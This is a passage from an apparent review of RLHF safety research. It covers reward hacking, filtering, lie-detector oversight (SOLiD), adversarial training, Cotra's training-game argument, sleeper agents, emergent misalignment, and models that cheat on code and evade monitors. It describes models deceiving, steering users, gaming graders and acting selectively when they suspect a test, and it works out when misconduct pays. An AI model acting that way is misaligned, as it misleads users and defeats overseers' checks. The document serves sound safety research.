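Developers can also add data to correct the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with examples of flaws that a policy had exploited. The researchers built about 15,000 new comparisons from answers the policy had written during training and added them to the original 30,000 or so. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The new policy's scores on MindEval, a separate evaluation, rose at first and then fell while its reward kept rising, just as had happened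 before the correction. The researchers concluded that a policy will probably find other flaws once developers have fixed the known ones.

### Filtering out harmful conversations

An outside judge can often tell when a user has approved something harmful. Anyone reading the conversation in which the assistant helped a pharmacist plan to sell stolen medication would know not to use it as a good example. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and flagged the harmful ones.

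| Filter | What GPT-4o-mini had to decide | What the researchers did with flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful | Discarded them |
| Constitution | The same, guided by a written set of principles | Discarded them |
| Five-point | How harmful the behaviour was, from 1 to 5 | Discarded those that scored above 2 |
| Negative training | Whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful | Used them as examples of disapproved answers |

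The five-point filter was strict. Its cut-off was roughly the level of harm GPT-4o-mini assigned to the therapy model's answers before any training on ratings, so a much lower cut-off would also have discarded ordinary answers.

Filtering often reduced harm, and by more than mixing in safety data did, but no version was clearly best. The five-point filter and negative training each had some advantage, but their benefits did not add up when they were used together.

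In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect and point out that customers would probably have discovered the lie themselves. A customer who has decided not to travel may never learn that the booking system failed.

The researchers had expected the filter to do well here. Its input included the error message that the customer could not see, and its instructions explicitly gave hiding such errors as an example of deception. It still let the steering through. GPT-4o-mini apparently could recognise this tactic, because the researchers also used it to measure how often the assistant steered customers away. But they had written that measurement to look for steering, while the filter's instructions covered harm in general and gave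 concealment as the example. A developer can add steering to the instructions after noticing it, but that does not address tactics nobody has noticed yet.

The filter also missed much of the harm in the action-advice setting, where the assistant nudged users towards a bad decision by leaving out the risks. It did much better with therapy talk and political questions, where the harm was usually obvious. The conversations it passed in those two settings were far less harmful than the model's average answer. Yet the therapy model still learned extreme behaviour, and by the end of training the filter flagged almost all of its conversations.

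### How acceptable examples can teach harmful behaviour

Williams and colleagues think the therapy model learned from differences among the examples that passed the filter. None was seriously harmful, but some were a little more indulgent than others, and gameable users rated those higher. The model learned that indulgence gets approval and became more indulgent than any example it had trained on.

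A simple example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a user wants to start smoking again, and the assistant's possible answers range from firm discouragement at level 0 to enthusiastic encouragement at level 4. Before training, the model gives these answers 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the time. The filter discards every answer at levels 3 and 4. Users prefer more encouraging answers, so each round of training doubles the odds of each remaining answer relative to the one a level below it. Suppose also that this doubling extends to levels 3 and 4, even though the model no longer sees examples of them.

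| Rounds of training | Level 0: firm discouragement | Levels 1 and 2: passed by the filter | Levels 3 and 4: discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| 2 | 7% | 31% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 3% | 96% |

In this example, no answer at level 3 or 4 earned a reward. The filter kept these answers out of the approved set, but discarding them also removed anything that could have taught the model to stop at level 2. Negative training provides that signal by marking the flagged answers as bad. It is not clear why negative training did not work better.

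If this account is right, developers need to remove every harmful example from the training data and also make sure that slightly worse answers don't consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, even when all of them are acceptable. Williams and colleagues consider the second condition much harder to meet. A filter with a single cut-off doesn't enforce it, because it treats everything below the cut-off alike.

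The evidence for the account is indirect. Williams and colleagues inferred it because the model became harmful even though the filter removed most of the harmful therapy conversations. But some harmful conversations passed the filter, and a few serious ones might have been enough to teach the behaviour. Removing the remaining harmful conversations by hand and training again would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

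ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, report a related result in which such mistakes could not be the cause. They found that a model can become more prone to reward hacking after training on examples whose outcomes are all correctly labelled, even when the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. They produced the effect deliberately with a form of context distillation, which means training a model on answers written under different instructions from the ones it sees in training.

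The examples included written reasoning as well as final answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% mentioned that one of the test cases was wrong. A model could pick up an interest in passing tests from this, even though every solution was honest. Checking only the outcomes would not remove this influence.

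Filters can also work after training, by blocking a harmful answer before the user sees it. Used this way, GPT-4o-mini would have caught most of the harmful conversations in the therapy and political settings. But a therapy assistant whose filter blocks nearly every conversation with the people it was trained on is of little use to them. In the booking and action-advice settings, the filter would have missed the same subtle tactics it missed in training.

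### Sending suspected lies to careful raters

A developer with a limited budget for expert raters can save them for the answers that most need checking. Cundy and Gleave call their version of this approach SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It has four steps:

1. Careful raters label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer uses these labels to train a lie detector, a linear probe of the language model's internal activity.
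3. The detector scans the remaining answers. Careful raters judge the ones it flags, and cheaper raters, who can't recognise the lies and tend to prefer them, judge the rest.
4. The developer turns the judgements into comparisons and trains the policy on them, either through a reward model or directly with DPO.

In SOLiD, the detector only determines who judges each answer, so it influences the reward less directly than in the method of Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a probe's score from the reward. But the detector still affects which answers win, so its blind spots can affect the reward.

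To test the approach, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example gives an assistant background facts, including one it might have reason to hide, followed by a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one, a software fault has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies any problem and mentions that use of the app is up by 12%.

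The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts. They used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 5% for the final tests and the other 90% to train the models. With its threshold set to flag 1% of truthful answers, the detector caught about 91% of the lies in this material. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

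No people judged the answers in this experiment. The researchers simulated both kinds of rater by assigning rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to choose a winner at random for each pair, with these probabilities:

$$P(\text{undetected lie beats truth}) = \sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$$

$$P(\text{detected lie beats truth}) = \sigma(-1 - 1) \approx 0.12$$

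Cundy and Gleave's text gives the second probability as 5%, but their formula gives 12%. Getting 5% would require a gap of three points, the gap between a detected lie and an undetected one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with the same rewards, also gives 12%.

### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a share $q$ of all lies, and a model lies without any regard to whether a particular lie will escape. Its average reward is

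$$-1 \times q + 2 \times (1 - q) = 2 - 3q$$

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more on average only if $2 - 3q > 1$, which means that the detector catches less than a third of lies. An undetected lie earns 2 whatever the value of $q$, so a model that could predict which lies would go undetected would still gain by telling those, however few there were.

| Share of lies caught | Average reward for indiscriminate lying | Reward for a lie that escapes | Share of comparisons with the truth that lies win |
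|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2 | 73% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2 | 61% |
| 33% | 1.0 | 2 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 43% |
| 70% | −0.1 | 2 | 30% |
| 90% | −0.7 | 2 | 18% |

At a detection rate of one third, lies still win slightly more than half of the comparisons. A reward model that learned from the comparisons and couldn't tell the two kinds of lie apart would favour lying until the detector caught about 38% of lies. The break-even point therefore depends on whether the model learns from the assigned rewards or from the winners, but any reasonably good detector has a detection rate well above both figures.

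The same calculation shows why a developer might want a detector. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset of 120,000 answers in which one in ten is a lie. By labelling about 3,000 answers, careful raters could find the 300 lies needed to train a fairly crude detector. The detector would then catch 80% of lies and flag 5% of honest answers, giving the raters another 15,000 answers to check. If the raters instead checked 18,000 answers picked at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and indiscriminate lying would earn about 1.5 points, compared with −0.4 when the detector is used.

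This advantage lasts only as long as the model doesn't learn which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that, even with SOLiD, the best policy is still to deceive whenever the detector won't catch it.

### Honest and deceptive results

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these comparisons using either GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, an on-policy relative of PPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO is off-policy here because the model learns from existing answers. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

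When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO usually produced a model that deceived in more than 85% of its answers. When the detector caught more than 90%, GRPO produced mostly honest models. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and changed gradually rather than suddenly. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the contrast:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
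|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In training, the deceptive GRPO model learned to tell lies that the detector would miss. Lying indiscriminately would have earned it an average of only 0.29 points at a detection rate of 57%, far less than honesty, and almost all of its answers scored below the detection threshold used during labelling. The detector played no part after labelling, so the model learned this through the reward model.

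It is less obvious why GRPO produced honest models when the detector was more accurate. According to the formula for the best policy, at the experiment's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, an extra point of reward should have made even very rare undetected lies the usual answer. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that they earned more. A detector that misses 43% of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected in the training data, whereas one that misses 5% leaves about 3,000.

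They tested this idea by giving a second reward model the exact reward for every answer, so that it could learn from fewer examples. Policies trained with this better-informed reward model were generally more deceptive at a given detection rate. At 88% detection, the reward model recognised about 35% of the undetected lies, and the policy deceived in nearly 25% of its answers. At 70% detection, the reward model recognised about 55%, and the policy deceived in about 90% of its answers. The researchers doubt that the reward model's improvement explains all of this increase. But the experiment suggests that an accurate detector kept the models honest partly by making a remaining incentive to deceive harder for the reward model to learn, and a more capable reward model might learn it.

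A strong KL penalty also protects against deception if the starting model is honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$. When they lowered it below 0.05, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and the writing became increasingly repetitive. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether leading developers could use such a strong penalty, because recent training methods for reasoning models tend to use weaker ones.

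Models trained with DPO stayed fairly honest even with a very weak penalty, at least with the more accurate detector. DPO doesn't sample the model's own answers during training and uses only one pair of answers for each prompt, so the model has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses. However, on-policy methods generally produce better models, so a developer who switched to DPO would give up some quality. The original Llama model already deceived in 22% of its answers, often when the background facts described it as compromised and under orders to lie, or when the lie was trivial. A deception rate just under 25% after DPO is therefore not an improvement, although the 15% in the table is.

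Many of the deceptive GRPO model's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether a model has adapted to the labelling detector.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

Larger models might make matters worse, because their reward models can learn more from fewer undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the work on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used an on-policy algorithm similar to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point.

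The researchers measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and not flagged by a detector with a fixed threshold. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and it did not depend on the largest model, which the researchers could train only a few times. The evidence was weaker at lower detection rates.

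The incentive remained in the larger models. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap raters' preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this preference influenced the final rate of undetected deception about as much as how deceptive the model was just before reinforcement learning. The larger models were more honest at that stage, which more than offset their reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies. The encouraging trend therefore depends on large models continuing to be more honest before reinforcement learning begins.

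The group also tested a cheaper version of SOLiD that uses no careful raters once the detector is ready. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful answers flagged by mistake. In Cundy and Gleave's main set-up, with 60,000 lies and a detector that catches 80% of them, this would save 48,600 careful checks. Their early trials suggested that deception might rise again when the detection rate exceeded 90%, because the false alarms give the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise, and undetected deception in their experiments settled at roughly 10–20% with or without the careful raters.

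False alarms become a serious problem when the detector's training data differ from the answers it has to check. The researchers tried detectors trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which models are under pressure to deceive, and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple factual statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates for detectors that caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat:

| Detector's training data | Truthful answers flagged, Llama | Truthful answers flagged, Qwen |
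|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

These detectors still kept undetected deception low, but they would send many honest answers to the careful raters. If one answer in ten is a lie, the Qwen detector trained on DolusChat would flag about 10,700 answers out of 100,000, and 16% of those would be honest. With the lower MASK figure, it would flag about 47,700, of which 81% would be honest, and the developer would have to pay experts to check nearly half the data.

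A similar mismatch arises if developers train the detector on text from other models and then use it on the policy's answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a detector flagged more than half of truthful answers when set to catch a high share of lies. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely solved this, but that requires reliably labeled examples of the model's lies, which may be hard to collect if the model seldom lies.

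The cheaper version of SOLiD avoids the cost of checking false alarms, and it kept undetected deception low even when the detector flagged about half of the truthful answers. However, it treats all those truthful answers as bad. The researchers did not measure how this affects a model's usefulness or general ability, and they advise using the cheaper version only when false alarms are rare.

Other researchers have made detectors part of the reward, which gives the policy a more immediate reason to avoid setting them off. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that this could lead models to hide their deception, but that a large enough KL penalty or a suitably weighted detector penalty prevented it. Training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk, because the reasoning can start to look innocent while the misbehaviour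 continues.

Both studies of SOLiD simplify the problem in ways that matter for ordinary RLHF. Every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a lie, whereas raters in ordinary RLHF usually compare answers that differ in many other ways. The studies' raters follow a fixed rule, and a truthful answer earns the same reward whether or not it is helpful. The background facts also expose every lie, so a model judging the conversation could find them without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect probes to be more valuable when the text contains no evidence of a lie, but they did not test such cases.

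A lie detector also covers only part of what filtering is meant to catch. If the booking assistant talks a customer out of a trip without saying anything false, its answer is not deceptive under the definition used for DolusChat, so even a perfect lie detector would not send it to a careful rater.

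## Adversarial testing and safety training

Filters and lie detectors act only on what a model produces in training, so they cannot detect misbehaviour that would occur only in unusual situations that never come up there. Adversarial testers search for such situations, keeping the inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trying variations on them.

Developers use adversarial testing to evaluate a model, for instance before deciding whether to release it. They also train the model on the situations where it behaved badly, rewarding it for behaving well in them.

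### Measuring a model and training it

Adversarial testing is good at proving that a model can go wrong, because one clear case is enough. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models as autonomous agents and documented cases of the models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers.

An adversarial test that finds no problem proves much less than one that finds a problem. After incidents in which a Claude model attacked real computer systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

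Training a model on known failures makes them less useful for testing it. If testers find 200 inputs that make a model misbehave and the developer trains on all of them, a perfect score on those 200 afterwards is weak evidence that the model will behave well on other inputs. Holding back 50 of them for testing gives better evidence, but the same testers wrote all 200 by the same methods, so the inputs probably share features that the model can learn to recognise.

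### Why training on failures can end in two ways

A developer can plant opportunities to misbehave in the training data and penalise the model whenever it takes one. On these planted cases, a model that has stopped misbehaving altogether earns the same reward as one that has stopped only in situations that look planted, so the cases can't push training towards one or the other.

If misconduct earns no extra reward in the rest of training, a policy that avoids it everywhere and a selective policy that avoids it only in adversarial tests receive equal reward. Which one training produces then depends on the starting model, the KL penalty and which policy is easier to learn. If misconduct is sometimes rewarded, because a hurried rater approves a false report or a faulty checking program accepts a fake solution, the selective policy receives more reward.

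A little algebra gives the conditions. Let $p$ be the chance, given everything the model can see, that an opportunity is a planted one. Taking it earns $g$ more than behaving well if nobody notices, and costs $\ell$ if it was planted. Misconduct pays on average only if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,\ell, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

With a penalty nine times the gain, misconduct raises expected reward only when $p$, the probability that the opportunity is planted, is below 10%. If half of the opportunities in training are planted and look exactly like the rest, the best policy is to behave well everywhere. To gain from misconduct, the model would need a clue more than nine times as common in genuine opportunities as in planted ones. Such a clue might exist if test scenarios are shorter or tidier than real work. More realistic tests make such clues harder to find, and a penalty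 of 99 times the gain raises the required ratio to 99. Neither measure helps when the model can be sure that an opportunity is genuine.

A model can do all of this without any concept of a test, since it may only have learned to behave well on inputs with certain features. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

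### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a very capable model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Cotra assumes that the company keeps making its models as powerful as it can, that this training scales up to models able to do scientific research by themselves, and that the company takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra offers the assumptions about the company as a starting point for discussion and doesn't claim they are true.

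Such a model would understand a lot about its own training and the people who judge it. Because those people make systematic errors, training for high ratings favours a model that always looks safe and helpful but misleads them when that would raise its ratings. Cotra calls this playing the training game. Cotra also argues that the model would probably seize control once people could no longer supervise it, but the argument about incentives does not depend on that prediction.

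One obvious remedy Cotra considers in an appendix is to have well-informed evaluators judge how the model treats less informed people, so that telling flat-earthers what they want to hear earns a bad rating. Cotra expects this to stop some kinds of deception. But a model could always act as though the best evaluators the company could hire were reading, and still gain from whatever those evaluators get wrong. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, using only its brightest scholars as evaluators would not have made complete honesty the model's best strategy.

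A more varied pool of evaluators might make a model less manipulative, because it would be harder to predict who was judging. The model could still use clues about the evaluator, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

Cotra similarly argues that adversarial training, by penalising a model for taking planted opportunities to tamper with its ratings, would make it warier of real ones, raising $p$ in the inequality above. But if the model found a security flaw using knowledge that no human had, it could be confident that nobody had planted the flaw, so $p$ would be close to zero and hardly any penalty would deter it. Developers could also penalise misconduct that they discover later, but Cotra expects this to teach the model to avoid only what people might plausibly discover.

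### Replies to the argument

In the comments under the essay, Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, asked why training would select a model that aims at reward. Turner pointed out that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain directly produces high reward, yet they don't wire up their own brains. Cotra answered that the claim was about behaviour. Models with many different motives might play the training game, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, pushes towards whatever scores higher.

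That settles the point about incentives, but a model's motives still affect how it behaves in situations that training never covered, and Turner's question remains open there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* later expanded the list of possible motives, arguing that some close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

Another commenter suggested that habits that already earned good ratings would keep earning them once a model understood its situation, so the model would face little pressure to think about reward. Cotra replied that in nearly every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about reward and being not quite candid. With a light KL penalty, a slight advantage is enough to change behaviour greatly.

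Ivan Vendrov found some hope in the fact that training changes a model in small steps. A model's first attempts at manipulation should be clumsy, so evaluators could catch and penalise them before the model became skilled. Another reader said this could fail if the model could judge its own skill and waited until it expected to succeed. But a model that waits for this reason is already aiming at reward, so the scenario depends on part of what Cotra set out to show.

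Cotra also conceded that more careful methods would narrow the gap in reward between honest and dishonest policies. Evaluators could keep to questions they are sure about, use AI assistants, or check whether different versions of a model give consistent answers. The formula for the best policy shows how much this could help. If a model is dishonest 5% of the time before training and $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises the rate to about 28% when dishonesty earns 1 point more than honesty, but only to about 6% when it earns 0.1 points more.

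In 2022 Cotra found it hard to name simple experiments that would change her mind, because models at the time lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

### Good behaviour in chat, misconduct in agentic tasks

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained models on a series of tasks that they could game. Training the models out of the milder gaming reduced their later tampering with their own reward but didn't end it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) built backdoors into models and found that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could also make a model better at recognising its backdoor trigger, which hid the bad behaviour more thoroughly.

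MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment disappeared on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

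The safety training taught the models to behave well in conversations, and the chat-style tests then measured only that behaviour, so the models may not have been hiding anything.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar pattern on a small scale by training models to imitate examples. They first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Earlier work had shown that this can lead a model to express extreme views and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. On standard questions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. When the questions included cues that resembled the coding examples, the rate was ten times as high, but still only 0.41%. The chat training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, but standard tests would miss what remained.

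Mixing the good and bad examples together worked much less well than training on the good ones afterwards. On standard questions, GPT-4o's answers were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of the mixture, so the standard test gave little indication of how much bad data the model had seen. With the cues, the rates were 22.3% and 25.0%. One likely reason mixing works less well is that the bad examples keep training the model to misbehave in coding contexts while the good ones train it to show restraint elsewhere, and a model can fit both by behaving differently in each context. When the chat examples come afterwards, the model is no longer being trained on the bad ones.

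*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could often prevent the misalignment.

Safety training can also fail because a model applies good behaviour too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in a setting where the same behaviour was wrong. Misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

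### Misconduct in tasks that look graded

To study the effect of faulty training tasks, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, August 2026). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model hacked, cheated and gamed benchmarks, but it did no worse than an ordinary Claude model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only by making the situation look like a graded task.

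Qi and colleagues' model behaved badly when it expected grading, presumably because its training had rewarded cheating on graded tasks. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will learn only to pass safety tests and will behave badly when it doesn't expect grading. A test with an obvious grader can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it will be in ordinary use, depending on what its training rewarded.

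Astral Codex Ten suggests that the misconduct did not spread because a model may treat cheating a grader as excusable. Earlier researchers had similarly found that training a model to write insecure code for a stated harmless purpose does not make it misaligned more generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such data and found almost no misalignment on standard questions. However, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions recalled the training examples, so an excuse may confine misconduct to certain contexts without removing it.

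Two other explanations depend on the kind of behaviour or the kind of grader. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist proposes that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to get a high score do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders with looser criteria, which it can only flatter or gently manipulate. If models treat people as the second kind of grader, they will misbehave towards people in subtler ways. This offers limited reassurance about RLHF, because flattery is one of the main concerns there.

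It is also unclear how many ordinary tasks a model would treat as graded. For example, a programmer's request for code that passes a set of tests is very similar to a graded task.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Tests and penalties don't cover every situation, so a developer might hope that a model that has been taught its principles well would behave well in the situations they miss. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it character training, which teaches a model to follow a written account of its character, often called a constitution.

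The researchers used a constitution that required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included a preference for America and for certain cheeses, which was easy to measure because the original model lacked it. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on answers it had written with access to the constitution, and finally by reinforcement learning, with a judging model scoring its answers against the constitution. They made three versions of the constitution with different reasons for the same rules, but the reasons made little difference to the results.

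In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten in a particular style, and to penalise it for answering the same requests in their plain form. Adversarial training creates much the same incentives when testers have a blind spot, because it penalises the misconduct they test for but can reward misconduct they miss.

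Before this training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of rewritten requests that were not in the training data. Halfway through, it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for the character-trained models, but by the end the rates were about the same. Harmful answers to plain requests stayed rare, so a test that used only those requests would have found little wrong. When the researchers had the constitution judge score some of the other prompts during this training, the character-trained models still reached 65%. A model whose constitution omitted the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the delay did not come specifically from that rule.

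Character training had a larger effect on the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example by reading a rule so narrowly that it no longer covered the request. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the increase remained. The reasoning can alert anyone monitoring the model that something has gone wrong, but it can't establish what produced the answers.

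Khursheed and colleagues see a parallel in the Claude incidents, where a model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and tentatively attributes this to changes in its training environments.

In a further run, the researchers trained the original model with a cue related to grading. It learned to give harmful answers to 96% of requests with the cue and under 1% of those without it. Its reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers included the grader's preferences as a reason to comply. This is direct evidence that training can produce the selective behaviour Cotra described, though the researchers designed the reward to produce it.

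### Cheating on code and the monitors that look for it

In their other main experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. They then tested the models on tasks whose checks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Two character-trained models reached 52% and 13%, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

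Mixing in single-turn questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the text the models generated in training, did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks. It did reduce cheating on a set of mostly non-coding, single-turn tasks, where the two models cheated 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. As in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, safety training in conversation improved behaviour on similar tasks but not on agentic ones.

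The researchers also had three language models act as monitors, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest solutions. On tasks based on real software projects, all three caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. Most of this gap arose because the models cheated on different tasks. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught the hacks about equally often, so there is little sign that character training made a model better at disguising a given hack. Character training may have discouraged the more blatant cheating and left the kind that is harder to spot, but the experiment does not establish this.

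The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to commercial models. Half of the prompts in the first experiment used the special style, every coding task in the second allowed cheating, and all the results come from one small model that went through character training once for each constitution.

### Where safety training lasted

The effects of other safety training have lasted better through later training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Khursheed and colleagues report that the effect weakened only slightly when the models were given more reinforcement learning to improve their abilities. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) likewise reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that the effects of training on documents about a constitution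 lasted through later training for harmlessness.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that safety training lasted in these cases because later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. This fits the inequality above, since a selective policy has no advantage when $g$ is zero. Their results for behaviours they did not reward also fit. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often on an honesty test, but the character-trained models lied barely more than before. After training on hackable code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on the single-turn tasks.

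The most direct comparison is a control run in which the same two character-trained models received 50 steps of reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The models then cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of the impossible coding tasks, compared with 52% and 13% after training on hackable tasks. Each model went through the control only once. Even after this training, lying on the honesty test rose from about 18–19% to 25% in one model and 23% in the other.

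The effects of safety training can also fade when later training doesn't oppose it, although an opposing reward makes this more likely. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* that ordinary capabilities training erased some of the effects of earlier alignment training.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved the models' abilities, and the improvement generalised. However, the AI systems were optimising scores on safety benchmarks, and a model that had learned to recognise such benchmarks could also score well on them.

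Training a model for safety on some tasks and testing it on very different ones, where misconduct is still rewarded, would give better evidence. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) points out that earlier experiments studied the conflict between reward and good behaviour only in particular settings, and that nobody can list every real requirement in advance. The researchers therefore generate many different tasks in which the reward conflicts with the context, to study which shortcuts a model learns and whether a remedy that works on one task also works on others.

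## Detecting whether a model plays to its evaluators

A safe model and a model that has learned what safety tests reward both score well on a safety test, and repeating the test won't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to keep the task the same but change the evaluator, or the information the model has about the evaluator. If the model's behaviour changes, its good behaviour depended at least partly on the evaluator.

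Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user, and Wen and colleagues measured how often raters accept wrong answers. Both studies measured evaluators, so finding out whether a particular model has learned to adjust to its evaluator requires other tests.

### Comparing how a model treats different users

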